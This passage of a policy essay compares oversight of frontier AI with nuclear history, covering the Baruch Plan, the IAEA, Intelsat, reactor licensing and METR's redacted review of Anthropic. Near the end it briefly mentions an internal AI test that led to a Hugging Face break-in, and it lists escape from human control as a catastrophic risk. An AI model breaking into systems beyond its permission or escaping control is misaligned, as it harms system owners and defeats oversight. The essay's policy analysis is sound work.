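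On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal in the California case was also unresolved in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

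For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain but cannot forbid its contractors to deal with Anthropic elsewhere. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but the company kept both restrictions and completed its listing. So the government can hurt a large developer that refuses its terms, but doing so did not give it control of the technology. When DuPont declined to stay at Hanford in 1946, the government found another contractor and went back to DuPont four years later.

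### Security, accountability and the race

Security is the best argument for a state project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND Corporation research suggesting that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A single project would also end the race among American companies, and elected officials would make decisions that executives now make. Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic was that its executives were making such decisions.

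The nuclear record on security is mixed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union despite the fences and censorship, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949. Secrecy was more effective at keeping information from the American public. In December 1949, the government deliberately released radioactive iodine from Hanford in an experiment, and people living downwind did not find out until 1986. A state can protect models without classifying everything about them, but the officials who decide what to classify would have an incentive to hide their own mistakes.

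A national project could also replace a race between companies with a more dangerous one between states. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, American investigators had good evidence that Germany was far from building one, yet the work sped up. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AGI project's leaders to keep the option of abandoning a fast route to AGI if they find it cannot be made safe. Abandoning it would be hard for an organisation that Congress had funded to win the race. She accepts that a badly run project could do more harm than the present arrangement.

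The concentration of power is harder to fix. Anthropic's two restrictions concerned surveillance of citizens and weapons that kill without human control, the uses most feared by people who worry about an overly powerful government. Inside a state project, no company could refuse these uses. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project prepare for an internal power grab, and a board with authority from Congress could refuse some orders. But the joint committee that oversaw atomic energy also had strong legal powers, and over three decades it became one of the industry's most reliable supporters. Congress abolished it in 1977. An AGI board would be more likely to stay independent if its members had no career prospects in the project and could tell the public when they had been overruled.

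## Ownership shared across countries

Countries that own a project together have reasons to watch one another, which might prevent abuses of power more reliably than a committee inside one government. Joint ownership can also give a rival country less reason to start its own project. Governments have tried or proposed joint ownership for nuclear energy, particle physics and satellites, and each precedent now has a counterpart among proposals for AGI.

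### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, the US State Department set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy under Dean Acheson, the department's under secretary, and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Robert Oppenheimer led its technical advisers. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, finished in March, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium and keep searching for new ones. The authority would also do all dangerous work itself, such as making plutonium or enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction). It would license countries and companies to do safer work.

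The committee wanted international ownership because it did not think inspection would be enough. If countries could mine uranium for power stations, an inspector who found a mine would still have to work out what the government meant to do with the ore. If no country could lawfully run a mine, finding one would be enough to establish a violation. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed taking away countries' legal right to every activity it classed as intrinsically dangerous. The international authority would spread its plants around the world so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory.

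According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, this scheme relied on openness and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union more than on immediate punishment. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it at the United Nations. On June 14, Baruch told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He wanted to add swift penalties for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would wait until the controls were working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

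Days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that countries would ban and destroy nuclear weapons before agreeing on controls. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. It would also have lost its veto, its main protection in an organisation where the Americans had far more allies. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building them.

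Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined" because mistrust and conflicting interests around the world would probably have defeated any plan. They think the American administration had itself given up hope by mid-1946. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952.

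Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against concluding too much from the outcome of a single case, especially one where historians know much less about the Soviet side. The sequencing problem probably still applies to AI. Any plan for shared control has to specify what the leading country gives up, and when, in terms its rivals can check.

### An inspector that does not own the industry

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a much more modest job. Governments and companies own the nuclear plants and material, and the agency checks that nobody diverts the material to weapons. It does own one reserve of reactor fuel, in Kazakhstan, for countries that lose their normal supply. Most of its inspection rights come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare their nuclear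 material to the agency, while five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons.

Inspection is largely accounting. Inspectors weigh and sample material, compare the results with the operator's records, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They work to fixed quantities set by the agency, which assumes that a country might be able to make a bomb from 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

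Inspection works much better at declared nuclear sites than at secret ones. Iraq hid an enrichment programme in the 1980s, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency then drew up an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it. The agency also cannot enforce the rules itself. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

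### CERN, Intelsat and Urenco

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its members, now about 25, each have one vote on its council and contribute roughly in proportion to national income. Its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public. Members share results easily because they have little to gain from keeping them secret.

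Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite system, was much more like a business. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set it up under interim agreements in 1964, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Members contributed capital and paid to use the satellites, and in return they received a share of the earnings and free access to its inventions. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created for the purpose, managed the system and hired other firms to build it.

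Votes depended on use, which members first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60% of the votes, and it was guaranteed at least 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision needed 12.5% on top of the American votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over certain matters, such as the budget or launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. On those matters, the Europeans could therefore delay the United States but not block it indefinitely.

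The Americans gave up some long-term control in exchange for speed. They kept the negotiations small and outside the UN, where they feared Soviet delay, and signed the agreements two years after Congress authorised the project. In return, they promised to renegotiate the agreements later. From 1973, new agreements capped the American vote at 40% and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat. By then the system had covered the globe for four years. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001, after competition from cables and other satellites had weakened the case for a shared system.

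Urenco is an example of joint ownership in a more dangerous industry. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium together, and the company they created still supplies fuel for power stations. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at one of its Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs home, where they became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A security failure at one subcontractor had put all three owners' secrets at risk. Pakistan still needed years to build the machines and enrich enough uranium, whereas someone who steals an AI model can use it almost at once with suitable computers.

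| | Atomic Development Authority (proposed 1946) | IAEA | CERN | Intelsat in its early years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Meant to cover the world | About 180 countries | About 25, mostly European | The United States and its allies first, then many others |
| Voting | Baruch wanted no veto over penalties | One vote per country, with a smaller board for most business | One vote per country | In proportion to use, with extra votes needed for major decisions |
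| Funding | Not settled | Members' dues and voluntary payments | Dues linked to national income | Members' investment and charges for use |
| Access to results | Licences for safe civilian uses | Technical help for members; owners keep their plants | Open publication | Satellite service, inventions and a share of earnings |
| Enforcement | Sole legal right to dangerous work, with penalties | Inspection, then referral to the Security Council | None over rival laboratories | Limits on rival systems, which members later relaxed |
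| AGI counterpart | A consortium with exclusive rights | An inspection agency | A CERN for AI | An Intelsat for AGI |

### Four proposals for AGI

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. The proposal is the closest counterpart to the Baruch Plan, and it has the same problem of persuading the leading country to give up its lead and the others to stop trying to catch up. It would be harder to set up in one respect, because the US government owned its nuclear plants in 1946 and could have handed them over, while AI companies belong to shareholders who would expect compensation.

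An inspection agency would not change who owns AI projects. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, with powers to inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Companies would find this easier to accept than a consortium. But inspectors need rules to enforce, and governments have not agreed on an AI equivalent of the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

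A CERN for AI would pool governments' money and researchers in one laboratory. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, objects that it would need enormous public funding, might move too slowly to compete with companies, and would struggle to stop spies among staff from many countries. The funding gap is very large, since Anthropic's share offering raised about $94 billion, enough to run CERN for more than fifty years at its current budget. CERN's openness is also a poor fit for a laboratory whose results could be stolen and misused. The model suits research on testing and safety much better, because most of those results are safe to publish.

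Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the most detailed plan for the Intelsat version, though Forethought describes it as work in progress. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. All members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the models, and would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It would then have enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

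The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed to stop frontier training, whether or not they joined, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its trained parameters, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

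These rules limit American power less than they seem to. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity, but only countries could vote. If companies bought all 23% and the treaty counted only the remaining shares in votes, the United States would hold 52 of 77, just over two-thirds. American power would then be limited mainly by the need for five other founders to agree.

Forethought also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project. Half the data centres would be abroad, the leaders of every founding country would have access to a switch that shuts the centres down, and no single country would hold a complete, readable copy of a model. These safeguards have to work against a government that controls the buildings and could try to bypass the switches, which is a much harder engineering problem than protecting a data centre from outsiders.

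Allies might accept this plan, as they accepted Intelsat, because the alternative was an American system in which they had no say. China's position would be closer to the Soviet Union's in 1946. Forethought would encourage China to join, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier, although Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. But China would have to stop its own frontier training and accept a minority stake in a project that its main rival largely controlled. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. China might well prefer that to joining, and the race between the two largest AI powers would then continue.

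Forethought only tentatively favours an international project, and worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. It published such a specific plan mainly because a sudden change in political opinion might give governments very little time to design one.

### Bostrom's Open Global Investment model

Bostrom would leave private companies in charge and let people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. The host country would still regulate the companies and could block a dangerous product, but it would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. The model works with one leading company or several, and Bostrom does not choose between them.

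In his fullest example, a single American company lists its shares, and investors from any one foreign country can together hold up to perhaps 20%. Some shares carry more votes than others, and only citizens of countries that accept a common set of AI rules can buy them. The company puts some data centres abroad to make seizure harder. A group of countries could also hold digital keys that keep the centres running. For example, if the centres needed regular signals from at least four of nine countries, any six could shut them down by withholding theirs, but no single country could.

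Much of Bostrom's argument depends on AGI arriving soon. A treaty organisation could take years to negotiate and would have no track record to reassure its members, while company law and stock markets already exist and investors broadly trust them. Private investors would supply most of the money. The companies would be less likely to resist because they would keep their projects. Governments could begin immediately and add inspections or treaties later. Foreign investors would share in the profits, which might make their governments a little less desperate to win the race, though Bostrom does not expect this to make America's rivals abandon their own projects.

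Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer than nationalisation. An American state project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything, he puts such a project at about 0.96 and worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. The second figure assumes that AGI companies' shares are spread as widely as shares in general. This assumption favours his model, because founders and early investors own so much of these companies. Bostrom acknowledges that poor people would have almost no influence under either arrangement unless governments or charities bought shares for them.

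Anthropic's listing in November 2026 moved the industry towards this model. Foreigners can buy its shares, and a foreign government could buy the $2 million of stock needed to sue over the directors' balancing duty. But the new shareholders got a much larger share of the profits than of the control.

The host government has not made the promises Bostrom wants either. The US government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 over a contract dispute. Investors still bought the shares, so a company may not need the promises to raise money. They matter more for convincing a rival government that the United States would not seize the company once AGI arrived, and the dispute has probably made that harder.

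A larger gap is regulation, which Bostrom calls the other half of the picture and mostly leaves to governments. Wide share ownership does not make a company test its AI systems properly, and shareholders in many countries may be just as keen on a fast release as shareholders in one. With federal AI legislation stalled, the United States in late 2026 has much more of the investment that Bostrom's model calls for than of the regulation.

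### The uranium objection

In 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that nuclear control was feasible because large-scale production of bombs or power required uranium. It said preventing misuse would be far harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Critics of nuclear comparisons think AI is much closer to clay than to uranium. Its ingredients are electricity, data, widely known methods and chips that also have many harmless uses. One theft or deliberate release can also put copies of a finished model beyond anyone's control.

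Progress in software would also make inspection harder. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four. Better designs have also reduced the uranium needed for a bomb, but only a few-fold in eighty years. An AI inspection agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would bring in more companies and universities with ordinary reasons to own that many chips.

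The usual reply is that the most advanced AI still depends on scarce chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Forethought describes both companies as currently irreplaceable. In that respect, AI could be easier to control than uranium, which more than a dozen countries mine. Satellite images can also show the power lines and cooling equipment of the largest data centres.

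In 2026 this reply is still strong for the next frontier training run. It would be very hard for a country to secretly assemble hundreds of thousands of advanced chips and the electricity to run them, even if outsiders could not tell what the chips were computing. The reply is weaker for countries willing to stay a year or two behind, because China makes its own AI chips, though fewer and less efficient ones, and companies around the world already own millions of other AI chips. The reply fails for models whose parameters are already public.

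Controlling chips could therefore buy time, but it could not provide the lasting monopoly that the Atomic Development Authority was meant to have. The amount of time would depend on how fast software improves. Forethought thinks the United States would be most willing to share a project if its leaders expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. It considers the possibility that software could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. A run that needed 100,000 chips would then need one. The project would stay ahead as long as it kept the methods behind this gain secret, but if they leaked, limits on chips would no longer protect its lead.

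### Where governments stand

No government has committed to joint ownership of an AGI project. Current negotiations are about common rules and are at an early stage. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on November 23, 2026, at the end of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes a more modest request, for countries to "begin discussions". The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models.

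This is closer to the IAEA than to Baruch's authority, but it has no inspectors or binding duties so far. Guterres had argued in September that isolated pauses nobody can verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The day after the Barbados summit, he told the Security Council that nuclear energy, aviation and medicine had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

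The AI researcher Stuart Russell has suggested the UN body that coordinates aviation safety standards among national regulators as another model. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reports that he favours a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties first and allows for more specific rules as the technology changes. He made the suggestion in 2025, when a group of AI specialists was asking governments to agree on binding "red lines" by the end of 2026, a deadline governments are about to miss.

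Countries that own no part of a developer may still have some leverage as customers. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants the sale of a frontier model to be conditional on the buyer having the right to cut it off in an emergency. President Emmanuel Macron of France wants companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI safety, before they can sell in participating markets. According to allAfrica, Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. A large market such as the European Union could credibly threaten to exclude companies that refuse such conditions, but Barbados would need to act with others.

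The Next Web reported that the United States and China were not among the Paris Call's first signatories on November 9. The White House has preferred voluntary commitments from companies. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, but as a forum that would not jointly own frontier projects. Without these two countries, a framework could set standards for most of the world's users but leave out the governments with the most power over developers. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them.

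## Licensed private operators and industry self-regulation

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nobody diverts nuclear material, but it leaves reactor safety mostly to national regulators. In the United States, private companies run most power reactors, and two outside bodies oversee them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a federal agency that can shut a plant down. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private body that the industry set up to inspect itself, and it has no legal power.

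### What a reactor licence involves

A company that wants to run a reactor must first persuade the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the design, the site and the company are adequate. It submits a safety analysis covering the accidents the plant must withstand. NRC staff and a separate committee of experts review the analysis, and members of the public who would be affected can ask for a hearing. A licence lasts up to 40 years and can be extended by up to 20 years at a time. Control room operators also need personal licences.

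The licence also lists the equipment that must be working, such as backup pumps, and limits how long the reactor may run without it. If a pump is still broken after the allowed time, often three days, the company must shut the reactor down without waiting for an order. An AI model, by contrast, normally keeps running until somebody decides to stop it.

NRC inspectors have their offices at the plant and can go almost anywhere in it unannounced. The agency moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the company. The company must telephone the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency and within four or eight hours of many lesser events. Written reports follow within 60 days, and other operators can learn from them. The NRC can suspend a licence immediately if it thinks safety requires this.

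### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

Most of this system existed by March 28, 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators, all licensed, misread their instruments and thought the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, but insurers still had to compensate people living nearby.

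Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake without doing any damage. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos about it, but their warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The NRC had licensed each plant separately, and neither it nor the industry had a reliable way to make operators at one plant learn from events at another. President Carter's commission criticised the NRC as well as the company, and told the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities founded INPO that December.

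INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. Many team members are on loan from other utilities, so they know what good work looks like and where people cut corners. They spend much of their time watching operators and maintenance crews, whereas a regulator might concentrate on compliance with written rules. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and reports its findings to the company's chief executive. Each year it also shows the assembled chief executives how their plants compare.

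The public doesn't see INPO's ratings and has much less access to its reports than the NRC does. A campaign group tried to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them, partly because companies might stop handing over such material if it became public.

Insurance gives companies a further reason to cooperate. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, explains that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, requires its members to belong to INPO. The NRC requires reactor owners to insure against the cost of stabilising and cleaning up their own site, and most get that cover from the mutual. A company that left INPO could therefore put its licence at risk.

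### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known intervention was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO had repeatedly warned management about poor standards, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room and ordered the company to shut down both reactors.

The company's plan for restarting the reactors concentrated on the operators, but INPO thought the real problem was the company's management. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, took the very unusual step of sending the company's board a damning assessment, which called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The NRC also received the criticism. Within a few months, the company's president resigned and its chairman and chief executive retired early. The reactors stayed shut until 1989.

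Trout, drawing on *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, cites the case as proof that INPO has considerable power. The case shows that a private body can bypass a chief executive. But INPO's private warnings had failed for years, and its letter arrived after the NRC had closed the plant, when the company needed permission to reopen it. I doubt the same letter would have led to anyone's removal if the reactors had been running and making money.

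### Whether INPO made reactors safer

American reactors improved. Their output rose from about 56% of capacity in 1980 to about 88% in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from around seven a year to around one by the mid-1990s. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. After the accident, the NRC also tightened its rules, and companies rebuilt control rooms and bought simulators. INPO inspected every plant, so there are no uninspected reactors to compare. Researchers who studied the institute closely, including Rees, judged it very effective and gave convincing accounts of how it changed behaviour, but they couldn't separate its effect from the regulator's.

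INPO also missed years of damage at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. INPO had visited the plant over the years the damage built up, and resident NRC inspectors had missed it too. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant for an inspection, then agreed to let it run a few weeks longer.

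Supporters attribute INPO's success to unusual conditions. After Three Mile Island, the utilities believed that another bad accident anywhere could close all their reactors, so each had a reason to care about the worst performer. Only a few dozen utilities were involved, and their chief executives knew one another. Most sold electricity in separate areas at prices set by state regulators, so a utility lost nothing by teaching another how to run a plant better. The utilities also knew that the NRC would step in if they failed to police themselves.

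Peer review on its own has a weaker record. In 2005, six years before the Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear industry created an institute to carry it out. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that Japanese nuclear governance in those years encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formally complying with the rules.

### The binding rules for AI

No law in the United States requires a developer to get a licence before training or releasing a frontier model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the NRC's reporting rules. A large developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.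 The Act protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill that removed this ban.

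The European Union's AI Act goes further. As Kierans and colleagues explain, it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact. Developers must test these models, secure them against theft, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to make some older models comply.

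| | American power reactor | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | EU AI Act, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before starting | Licence | None | None | None, but the developer must notify the Commission |
| Inspection | Resident inspectors | None | None | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | One hour for a declared emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
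| Power to stop | Immediate suspension of the licence | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market |
| Largest fine | Daily fines for each violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million fine is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, so the state laws will work mainly through publicity and lawsuits. The EU's power to recall a model is a serious threat, but it concerns the European market. It would give the Commission little power over a dangerous, unreleased model that an American company was testing internally.

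Federal policy has mostly moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order to counter state AI laws, and a second order in June 2026 dealt with government access to models before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes disclosure under the June order as voluntary. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), a group led by the National Security Agency was to design a scheme giving the government access for up to 30 days. The government would need a company's permission for this access, which reverses the arrangement at nuclear reactors.

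### The accord and Anthropic's draft bill

The voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026 has several features of nuclear oversight but lacks the authority that backs them. Internal monitoring is one of its four layers (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Outside auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to work to prevent their models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the deal as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

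Trump said that day that he might create a ten-person board to police AI safety. He created a task force instead, which warned developers in October that they had to report and fix security incidents or face consequences. But Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that in November, task force officials advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for at least 12 months, because fear of punishment may deter companies from reporting.

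That worry is reasonable, and aviation regulators have long offered some protection to pilots who report their own mistakes. But the NRC can be lenient towards a company that reports a problem promptly because reporting is compulsory and inspectors are on site to notice what the company leaves out. An AI developer that stays silent is much less likely to get caught, so leniency gives it less reason to report problems.

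Anthropic has asked Congress for a stronger law. Its draft bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and admit independent evaluators, according to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026). The government could block a model's release if it determined that the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from human control. These figures closely match those in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

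The bill would put the burden of proof on the government, which would have to find Anthropic's model dangerous to keep it off the market. In nuclear licensing, the owner must show that a reactor is safe enough before starting it. The best defence of the bill's approach is that nobody can yet list the main ways a general-purpose model could fail and calculate whether its safety systems would cope, as engineers can for a reactor. Without such an analysis, a licensing agency might block every model or approve models on paperwork that shows little about their safety.

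Still, the word "imminently" means officials would need evidence of a specific, near-term disaster before release, and the developer would hold much of that evidence. A power over releases would also not cover internal tests, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Another federal proposal, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would put the development and deployment of frontier AI under federal oversight. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes outside audits and safety conditions for selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists obligations without spelling out the earlier steps that many of them depend on. An audit requirement, for example, achieves little until there are competent auditors and an agreed standard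 for them to apply.

### METR's access to Anthropic

The nonprofit evaluator METR has come closer than anyone to being a resident inspector at an AI company. For just over eleven weeks, ending in late October 2026, it had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic. They interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on training, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

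In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. But the report opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

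The redacted report gives readers METR's conclusions but only the weaker part of the argument for them. Much of the published argument relies on an index of benchmark scores, which METR estimates is rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The figure falls to 1.4 if the index includes other developers' models, and other methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions cover METR's analysis of what might slow progress. He accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, but thinks Congress should subpoena the full version.

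The access was still valuable because it revealed a discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report that no outsider could have found from the published one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR read was less definite and called it plausible that the company had passed that mark. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

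All of this depended on Anthropic's consent. The company had the right to veto publication of an earlier and much lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it redacted nothing. In October it announced better terms, promising METR "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the announcement, quotes the company as saying that it cannot veto publication. Anthropic can still require redactions in set categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they are justified.

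Anthropic compares this to the inspectors whom regulators post inside large banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last objection is the most serious. A utility pays most of the cost of its NRC inspections through compulsory fees, but it cannot remove the inspectors. METR is unpaid, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. An embarrassed company might not end the arrangement outright, since that would look bad, but it could answer questions slowly or interpret the redaction categories broadly.

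### An INPO for AI

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its own members. AI developers have the beginnings of one in the Frontier Model Forum, which four companies founded in 2023 to develop safety practices and share information about threats. The Forum does not inspect or rate its members. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that broader inspection is possible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot.

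Trout thinks the conditions behind INPO's success could be encouraged in AI, including through mutual insurance. Some already exist, since there are few frontier developers and the public tends to judge them together. In a September 2026 poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

Competition is the biggest obstacle. Other utilities could not win over Philadelphia Electric's customers when Peach Bottom closed, but a business that loses confidence in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic the same day. One developer's accident may therefore help its rivals as well as threaten them. Competition also makes peer inspection awkward. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic's safeguards would learn a lot about how Anthropic trains models, and Anthropic was unwilling to publish even METR's evidence because of what competitors might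 do with it.

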